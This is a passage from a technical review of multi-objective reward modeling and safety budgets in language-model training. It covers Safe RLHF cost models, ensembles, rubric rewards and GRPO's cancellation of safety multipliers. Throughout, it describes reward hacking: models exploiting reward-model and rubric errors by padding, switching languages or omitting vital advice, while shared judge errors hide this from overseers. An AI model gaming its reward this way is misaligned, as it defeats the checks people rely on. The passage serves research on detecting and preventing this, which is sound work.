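Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored that answer as unsafe. It also flagged a refusal to help steal government data, apparently because the refusal called such methods dangerous and unethical.

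They then checked the model against human labels on 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's own test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A new cost model they trained on the same data, using only the safety labels, correctly classified 444 of the safe answers and 526 of the unsafe ones.

These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. The old cost model was right about 58% of the 1,000 answers, whereas Dai and colleagues reported accuracy of at least 84% in every round. Peng and colleagues found that a public version of that model rated 44% of Alpaca's answers safe, close to the 47% that human annotators had called safe on a different set of prompts. A model that flags nine in ten safe answers as unsafe would have rated far fewer of them safe. The teams may have used different versions or cutoffs. An auditor would want to settle this before relying on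 any published average cost, and could try to do so with the public data and models.

Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking term in the loss. They argue that because five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, the rankings can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero merely because another answer is safer. In their worked example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9 and a slightly worse one gets about +0.1.

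The calculation doesn't seem to match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss includes the safety labels again in every comparison, so the labels' influence grows as fast as the rankings' influence. With one label term per comparison, the cost C of the worse answer settles where σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), so C = −0.45, which is still on the safe side. The errors that Pandit and colleagues found may be real, but they probably have another cause.

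### Using the two scores without retraining

A team can also use the two scores when the model answers, without changing the model. In the simplest version, the model writes several candidate answers and a program picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost. If one candidate has reward 5 and cost 4, and another has reward 3 and cost −1, the program picks the first when λ is below 0.4 and the second when λ is above 0.4.

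Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present LARA, a way to choose λ, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They collect several answers to each of a small set of prompts and search for the λ at which the average cost equals the limit. The search is easy because raising λ never raises the average cost in their formulation. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, they found a λ of 0.6. Lower values exceeded the cost limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. According to the learned scores, LARA balanced helpfulness and safety best among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better.

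LARA makes the trade-off easy to inspect, since an operator could log λ and both scores for every candidate. But an operator can also lower λ without retraining, and the change would be visible only if the value of λ were recorded. The calibrated value may also stop meeting the limit if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

The LARA study also tested whether an AI judge distinguishes helpfulness from harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues scored answers from all the methods with Safe RLHF's public reward and cost models, then had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rate the same two qualities from 1 to 10. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.13 for the separate models and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that both of GPT-4o-mini's ratings largely reflected a single overall judgment. Ratings reported separately may therefore not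 be independent measurements.

Changing λ made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the chosen answers. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge the two qualities, and they recommend relying on the separate models. Another possibility is that a higher λ selects answers that cost models rate as safer but that aren't much safer. The cost model that chose the answers and the one that graded them were trained on closely related data, so they may make the same errors. Human ratings of the same answers could distinguish between these explanations.

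## Several reward models at once: components and ensembles

Safe RLHF uses two learned scores because helpfulness and harm are different qualities. Other teams train several reward models to score the same quality and then compare the results. The two designs are easy to confuse because both produce several scores for each answer. Suppose one model gives an answer 8 and another gives it 2. If the first scores helpfulness and the second scores safety, both may be right, and the answer is useful but dangerous. If both score helpfulness, at least one is wrong.

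Reward models that score different qualities are components of a reward. An ensemble is a group of models that estimate the same quality. Averaging the scores loses information in both cases. With components, the average can hide a low safety score. With an ensemble, the average may be a better estimate than any single score, but it hides how much the models disagreed.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

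Researchers have used both designs against overoptimization, in which training keeps raising a reward model's score after the answers have begun to get worse. This happens when the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized answers against a small model and checked them with the gold one. To optimize the answers, they used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

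The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues related it to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original language model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n selection follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.5 and is back where it started at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β·log d in place of βd. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of data.

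Someone who watched only the small model's score would have seen steady improvement and had no reason to stop. If the reward is a sum of components, someone who watches only the total also can't tell which component no longer tracks what it was meant to measure.

### A limit on how far to trust each score

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the turning point in a reward with two components. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component, called METEOR, compares the wording of the model's line with a reference line from the original conversation. The other checks whether the two lines have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The team measured quality by averaging six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the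 reference and three for variety and length.

They first trained on each component alone. In both cases the quality measure rose and then fell. They called the component's score at that peak its proxy point. They then plotted quality against both scores and fitted a surface to the data. The highest point of that surface was not at the two separate proxy points, because the scores are correlated and training for one also changes the other. Limits taken from the joint surface worked better than limits found separately.

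Replacing one component may change the point at which another stops being useful, so a team would have to look for the limits again. Moskovitz and colleagues note as an advantage that a team can retrain or swap one component without affecting the others, which is true of the networks themselves but may not be true of these limits.

They tried several constrained methods, with limits of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. The best one keeps the language model as close as possible to its original state while holding each score at its limit. Its multipliers can become negative, so a score above the limit counts against the model. Unlike the budgets in earlier cases, which capped harm, these limits cap the reward scores themselves, on the assumption that a very high score probably means the model is exploiting the measure.

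This method and a variant that only requires each score to reach its limit both ended with better quality than training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the team used ten runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points. Constrained training was also more stable when they ran it three times as long. Moving the limits up or down by 10% made the results worse. A third constrained method, which maximized both scores without letting them pass their limits, did less well, and the team attributed this to unstable training.

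The experiment can't show that people would prefer the constrained model's lines. Moskovitz and colleagues chose their quality measure so that raising either component too far would lower it, and say they did not intend it to model human preferences. Their method also needs some access to the true measure, which in practice means paying for human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline, but with a single learned reward model, so it did not test how limits on several components interact.

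A limit of 0.48 is a claim that scores above it no longer indicate better answers. An overseer can check this claim, as they can check a safety budget.

### Five estimates of the same quality

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores R₁ to R_k into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, known as worst-case optimization
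- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer

A made-up example with five reward models and λ = 0.5 shows how they differ:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 9, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 4.0 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Sound | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.28 | 3.5 |
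| Padded | 6, 7, 6, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 | 2 |

One model overrates the off-topic answer so badly that this answer beats the sound one on the mean. The other two rules put the sound answer ahead. The off-topic answer's scores have a variance of 6.4, so a reviewer who looked at every answer with a variance above 1 would find it. But all five models overrate the padded answer. It wins under every rule, and the reviewer would miss it because its variance is only 0.4.

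Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a gold model with seven billion parameters. They trained the five members of each ensemble on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

In best-of-n selection, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average for a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy (flipped) ones. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimization but still needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

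Ensembles looked close to a solution in those experiments, where the labels were flipped at random. But human annotators may also make the same mistake repeatedly, such as preferring longer answers, and every member of an ensemble can learn that mistake.

### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving them 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing documents without factual errors.

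The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further. An auditor who compared only the accuracy figures would have thought the models interchangeable.

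Ensembles improved the results, especially when their members had been through separate pretraining. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original model's in these shares of cases:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five that share pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with separate pretraining | 90% |

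The rule for combining scores mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the ensemble did not prevent. Lists appeared in about 8% of the human-rated assistant answers but in roughly half of the answers after training. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which presumably left fewer chances for error. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble rewarded the habit. The researchers suggest that training pushes answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

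The choice of evaluator also affected the results. The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. Evaluating the reinforcement-learning runs with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, revealed more overoptimization.

Comparing members' scores also requires a common scale. As with Safe RLHF's harmlessness rankings, comparisons alone don't set a zero point, so one member might score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another even though both rank the answers in the same order. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by pushing the scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. An overseer who treats disagreement as a warning sign needs to know whether this was done, because without it a difference in scores may be a false alarm.

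### What disagreement can tell a reviewer

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the limitation doesn't depend on the particular ensemble. In a simple version of their model, each of J judges gives an answer its true quality plus a shared error c plus an error of its own, u. If these errors are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

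expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

The shared error c does not appear in the second line. With five judges and Var(u) = 1, expected disagreement is 0.8 whether Var(c) is 0 or 4. The variance of the average score's error is 0.2 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. Adding judges reduces only the part of this variance that comes from u.

No other calculation on the scores would reveal an error that all the judges share. If all five judges give an answer two extra points because it is long, their scores look exactly as they would if the answer were two points better. Finding the shared error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of a mathematical answer. A stronger AI judge can also provide this evidence, but its own mistakes then look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures that work in different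 ways.

Disagreement is therefore a better reason to examine an answer than agreement is a reason to skip one. Even so, the evidence for selecting by disagreement is mixed. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement improved a reward model no more than choosing them at random. A reviewer with time for 100 answers would probably do well to pick some at random.

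Ensembles remain the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), but running several large networks during training takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains one network to give a score and an interval around it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution. Either method would give an overseer an uncertainty estimate for each answer with less compute, although biased preference data could still produce a narrow interval around a wrong score.

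### Nineteen named scores

An ensemble can show that a score is doubtful, but not what the score is based on. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with ArmoRM, a reward model that rates each answer on 19 named qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A smaller network, called the gate, uses the prompt to assign each quality a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the ratings.

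Wang and colleagues suggest that if 40% of an answer's high score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, a person could see the bias and correct it. In their own work, they found that most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the correlation disappeared on a reference dataset. They could make this correction because verbosity had its own score. However, the correction may stop working during training, since a language model can learn to write answers unlike those in the reference dataset.

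The named scores did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the ordinary reward model it was built from scored 83.6. A model with over 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3.

The training signal is still one number, and the weights behind it change with every prompt. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the gate classifies the prompt as a chemistry exercise and assigns weights of 0.8 to helpfulness and 0.2 to safety, the dangerous answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it classifies the prompt as a risky request and assigns 0.4 and 0.6, the safe answer wins by 0.78 to 0.42. An auditor therefore needs the gate's weights for each prompt as well as the scores, whereas a fixed penalty has only one weight to check. Nothing prevents the gate from giving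 safety almost no weight.

Naming a reward model's outputs also doesn't make its internals simple. *reward-lens* (2026) measured the layer at which reward models form their preference between two answers. In a model with a single score, this was about the same late layer for every pair, while in ArmoRM, which has named outputs, it varied widely.

### Rubrics and the criterion that matters

In more recent work, the components are often written criteria. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. People can read the criteria, so a rubric is far easier to inspect than a learned score, but a model can still learn to exploit it during training.

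Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of reward hacking, one of which is a judge that gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet. They trained a language model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three stronger models from different companies check the criteria it newly credited at each stage. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

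The other cause is a rubric that omits something important. Even with the stronger judge in training, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

Because the criteria were separate, Mahmoud and colleagues could look for a reason. Criteria about what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met for errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A total score would have shown only the improvement. These figures don't prove that the weights caused the decline, and the three checking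 models may share errors, as the researchers acknowledge.

A complete rubric can also fail if adding up the scores lets an answer make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for advice about a feverish baby has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to tell the parent when to seek emergency care. An answer that meets only the other nine scores 0.9. An answer that gives the emergency advice and meets six others scores 0.7.

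*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in a small language model trained on medical rubrics. The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

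The researchers then kept the wording of the rubric and changed only how the results were combined. They grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also gives each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric, both better than summing the criteria, though the untrained model still did best on the physicians' criteria. The groups are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by meeting another.

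The fault could be detected before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the summed reward. Mentioning one more specific item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Like the crash test for driving rewards, this check needs only the reward function and a few well-chosen examples, so an outside auditor could run it if the developer shared the rubric and the judge.

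*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a template. An auditor would then have to know how often a safety criterion was missing from the reward.

### Testing one component at a time

A component also needs its own test. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) examines a shortcut in which a team checks a component's scores against overall success. Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if its format and result are both right, and one component checks the format. A common measure of such a checker is AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

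Early in training, most failures have the wrong format, so a perfect format checker does well. Later, nearly all answers have the right format, and the remaining failures are wrong for another reason. The checker gives these failures the same score as the successes. If q is the share of failures that have the right format, its AUC is

1 − q/2

In one experiment, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 as the language model improved, so the AUC of a perfect checker fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The team might conclude that the checker had broken and retrain it on recent answers, which contain almost no format errors. The retrained checker could then miss such errors when they return, for instance after a change of model.

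The same could happen to a safety component once a model rarely gives unsafe answers. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each component on answers that fail its own criterion and keeping such answers in the retraining data. In their experiment with electrocardiogram data, retraining a checker without enough of these failures led to more constraint violations later, and putting the failures back prevented this increase.

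## Safety budgets in GRPO training: when the separate signal fails to bind

A separate safety score can also lose its effect inside the training algorithm. Many teams now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. In its standard form, GRPO can cancel a safety multiplier completely, so the multiplier rises in the training log without changing the model's behavior. If the safety scorer's scores are wrong on average, training enforces a different limit from the one the team specified, or no limit.

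### How GRPO cancels a multiplier

For each prompt, GRPO has the model write a group of answers, scores them, and compares them with one another. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, and a larger advantage has a larger effect. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves the expense of that network.

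Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, but it also removes any factor that multiplies all the differences within a group. Suppose a model writes four answers to a harmful request, and a scorer estimates the probability p that each is harmful as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The basic reward is 1 − p and the safety budget subtracts a penalty of λp, so the total is 1 − (1 + λ)p.

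| Harm score | Reward at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 3 | Advantage at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.34 | −2.2 | −1.34 |

At λ = 3 the rewards are four times as far apart, but the standard deviation is also four times as large, so the advantages are unchanged. Han (2026) derives this cancellation in *Safety as a Budget* and observes it in training. In three runs with standard GRPO, the multiplier on harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the trained models were no safer than models trained without a budget.

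Other teams have found the same problem with reward terms unrelated to safety. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) applies a fixed penalty for each unverified look at an image, and proves that the penalty's size cancels out of the advantage when all the answers in a group are correct and differ only in how often the model looked. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds that standardization cancels the coefficient on an extra reward when that reward accounts for most of the differences in a group.

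### One denominator for reward and cost

The cancellation is only partial when the answers in a group also differ in some other reward. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out what happens then. They add up the weighted reward and the weighted costs to get a combined signal S. After GRPO standardizes it, each component j has an effective weight of

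λ_j · σ_j / σ_S

where λ_j is the weight that the training program set, σ_j is the standard deviation of that component within the group, and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined signal. A component counts for more in groups where it happens to vary more. And because every weight affects σ_S, raising one multiplier also changes how much the reward and the other costs count.

Standardizing the combined signal can make a model too cautious. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal under limits of 1% each on stepping in lava and running its battery low. When Girgis and colleagues standardized the combined signal, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. In a related test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 nearly eliminated contact with lava. The standardization formula may explain why. If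 all eight attempts in a group reach the goal and two touch lava, the lava is the only difference, and those two attempts get an advantage of −1.73 whether the lava weight is 0.01 or 0.5.

The same fault weakened a constraint in a driving experiment. Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan the next four seconds of a car's path while avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. The weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, and the weight on the main reward, which includes progress along the route, fell almost to zero. Yet the cars kept making more progress for much of the run, and the model never met the drivable-area target. In many groups, all 16 paths probably stayed in the drivable area or all 16 left it. Progress would then have been one of the few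 remaining differences between paths, and standardization would have scaled it back up to full size.

The repair is to standardize each signal separately and apply the weights afterwards:

A_i = λ_R·Z_R,i − Σ λ_k·Z_k,i

where Z_R,i is the standardized reward of answer i and Z_k,i is its standardized cost for constraint k. A weight near zero then stays near zero.

Girgis and colleagues compared methods by their scores on a public driving benchmark. The score averages progress, comfort and similar qualities, but a scene scores zero if the car fails any of four checks, such as not causing a collision. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car starts slightly out of position and has to correct itself.

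| Training method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO with the benchmark score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO with fixed weights, four versions | 0.445–0.623 | 0.347–0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO without the repair | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO with the repair | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training with fixed weights left the model worse than before in both stages, though the team tried only two sets of weights, and a longer search might have found better ones. Training on the benchmark score itself also made the model worse in both stages. A single failed check reduces that score to zero, which leaves the model no signal to learn from. The repair made a small difference in Stage 1 and a larger one in Stage 2, where the unrepaired version fell slightly below the starting model. PPO-Lagrangian, which trains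 a second large network to predict rewards and costs, did best in Stage 2. The table gives only one score per method, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

Even with the repair, the car stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of Stage 1 scenes, up from 88.7% without it but well short of the required 99%.

### MO-GRPO and GDPO

Two other groups had already proposed standardizing each reward before combining them, for reasons unrelated to budgets. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary GRPO favors whichever reward varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost nothing about the reward that varies less.

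They saw the effect when they trained models to translate English with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. A Llama model trained this way for Japanese raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually by answering in simple English instead. In the Chinese version of the task, the share of answers that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. With MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward and adds the results with equal weight, the share fell to 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for answers in the wrong language to ordinary GRPO reduced it to 1.2%, but in this case the team knew what to penalize.

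Multiplying one of the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change MO-GRPO's results. This invariance would have protected the courier robot when an engineer multiplied its task reward by five, but it would also cancel a safety multiplier if the program applied the multiplier to the cost before standardizing. MO-GRPO also weights the rewards equally, which Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge is a poor fit when one goal matters more than another, as with safety and style.

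*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different symptom. Suppose each answer can earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format. Under GRPO, a pair of answers with totals of 0 and 1 gets advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so does a pair with totals of 0 and 2. An answer that meets both requirements therefore gets no more credit than one that meets only one. GDPO standardizes the two rewards separately before adding them, so the second pair gets −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the sums across the batch of prompts to keep their size stable.

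GDPO still uses fixed weights, and Liu and colleagues found that these were an unreliable guide to what the model would prioritize. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Staying under the limit was much easier than solving the problems. Under both GRPO and GDPO, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. An auditor who saw weights of 0.5 for length and 1 for correctness in a training file would therefore have learned little about which the model prioritized. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on those problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

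Neither method sets a limit for the model to meet. Girgis and colleagues compared their method with GDPO on school mathematics problems, rewarding brevity and requiring at least 95% of answers to be correct. Their largest model met that minimum on the training problems but not on new ones, where it got 88.7% correct, compared with 76.8% for GDPO and 73.1% for constrained GRPO without the repair.

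### What the repair does to the multiplier's meaning

Standardizing a cost removes its original units. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardized cost is 4.1 higher than that of the others. If half of them break the rule, the gap is only 2. The same multiplier therefore penalizes a rare violation about twice as heavily as a common one, so the penalty per violation is no longer fixed. That may be a reasonable way to treat rare violations, but it was not a deliberate choice. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original constrained problem.

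A simpler repair is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed to remove a bias in GRPO. In the four-answer example, raising λ from 0 to 3 would then make every advantage four times as large, as it should. But the reward that varies most still dominates. Without the division, 70.7% of the Chinese translations in the MO-GRPO study were in another language, slightly more than with it. When Liu and colleagues tried the same change on a small model learning to call software tools, the model got the required format right 0% of the time, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO.

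*When Should a VLM Look?* combines the two repairs by standardizing the task reward but only subtracting the mean from the penalty. One more unverified look then lowers an answer's advantage by exactly the stated penalty. This seems the most convenient of the three for interpreting the coefficient later, although it has been tested less with safety costs.

### A biased scorer moves the budget

In Han's study, getting the multiplier into the update solves only part of the problem. Han trained a small vision-language model, which answers questions about text and images, under two budgets. One limited harmful help to 10% of answers to harmful requests, and the other limited refusals to 10% of legitimate requests. A second language model, with four billion parameters and no special training for the task, estimated the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal. Each budget had its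 own multiplier, capped at 10.

Such a scorer has two jobs. To compare answers to the same prompt, it has to rank them correctly. To tell whether the model is within its budget, it has to get the average right, which developers of scorers usually don't test. Let ε be the budget and b the scorer's bias, meaning its average estimate minus the true rate. If the multiplier settles somewhere between zero and its cap, the true rate is

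h = ε − b

With a budget of 10%, training holds the true harm rate at 7% if the scorer overstates harm by three percentage points, and at 13% if it understates harm by three points. If the scorer overstates harm so much that no policy can satisfy the budget, the multiplier rises to its cap. If it understates harm enough that the policy appears to be within budget from the start, the multiplier drops to zero and the constraint has no effect.

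Han's scorer ranked harmful answers fairly well, but it overstated refusals by 0.16, putting the average probability of refusal at 0.18 when the true rate was 0.02. With that error, the model would have needed a true refusal rate of −6% to meet the refusal budget. The scorer's estimate exceeded the budget by 0.08, so with a step size of 0.5, the refusal multiplier should rise by about 0.04 per step, or 3.2 over the 80 steps of training. In one run it reached 2.8. Training therefore put increasing pressure on the model to stop refusing, although it hardly ever refused a legitimate request, and this pressure worked against the harm budget.

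To correct the scores, Han collected about 200 labels for each question from a larger language model, and used them to convert each raw score into a calibrated one without changing the order. The calibrated scores went into the penalty and the multiplier's update. The basic reward kept the raw scores, because the conversion gives many slightly different answers the same score and would have hidden differences that the model could learn from. The table shows the share of harmful answers to about 1,000 adversarial prompts that Han kept out of training, averaged over three runs:

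| How the program computes advantages | No budget | Budget with raw scores | Budget with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | not tested | 10.2% |
| Each signal standardized first | same as standard GRPO | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| No division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Each repair did little on its own, but together they cut harmful answers by almost half. The reduction was larger on an unfamiliar benchmark that hides the harmful intent in images, where harmful answers fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. The model refused 4% of 100 held-out legitimate requests, compared with about 1% under standard GRPO. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5%, but the model then refused 25% of the same legitimate requests.

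A budget with a biased scorer can also increase harm. When Han repeated the experiment with a larger model that was already within both limits, the calibrated budget stayed inactive, as it should, while the uncalibrated one raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

Han tested the opposite bias with another scorer, a commercial model called Jev, by cubing its probabilities. Cubing preserves the ranking but makes harm look much rarer, since a score of 0.5 becomes 0.125 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.73. The harm multiplier never rose above 0.6 and soon returned to zero, which turned off the constraint in all three runs. As a result, 12.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% under the same budget with Jev's original scores. The training log would still have shown the model comfortably within the specified 10% limit. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained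 Multi-Objective Control* (2026) sets a minimum for its multiplier, which would keep some penalty on harm in a case like this but wouldn't correct the scores.

### The budget against a fixed penalty

Han also compared the budget with fixed penalties, using Jev's scores. In that run, the budget gave 7.6% harmful answers, and its multiplier peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the budget. Reusing the final multiplier of 1.42 as a fixed weight gave 12.0%, about the same as no budget.

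These figures come from one run each, and runs varied a lot. In three runs with different random seeds, the same budget gave 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%, and the last was hardly better than training without a budget. So the failure at 1.42 might be partly bad luck. Fixed penalties also still look fairly good in this comparison, because an ordinary search over a few weights could have found 2 without a multiplier.

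The good weight, 2, did not carry over to the open four-billion-parameter scorer, where it left 9.7% of answers harmful, compared with 7.1% for the calibrated budget. The uncalibrated budget did even worse, at 12.7%. The usual argument for budgets, that a limit keeps its meaning when other parts of the system change, held in this study only after someone had checked the scorer against labels.

Han also tried to fix the refusal budget by hand, loosening it from 10% to 26% to allow for the scorer's bias. This stopped the refusal multiplier from climbing, but harm stayed at 9.5%. A reviewer who saw the 26% limit in the specification might reasonably object, not knowing that a measured refusal rate of 26% on this scorer corresponds to a true rate of about 10%.

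### Checks beyond the stated budget

An auditor who finds a budget of 10% in a training specification should first compare the scorer's average with independent labels. A good ranking score can't replace this check, because cubing the probabilities would change their average but not their ranking. A few hundred labels may be enough to find a large bias, but they should cover answers from all of training. In Han's runs, the bias on refusals hardly changed, while the bias on harm changed as the model did, and early in training the scorer understated harm by 0.24.

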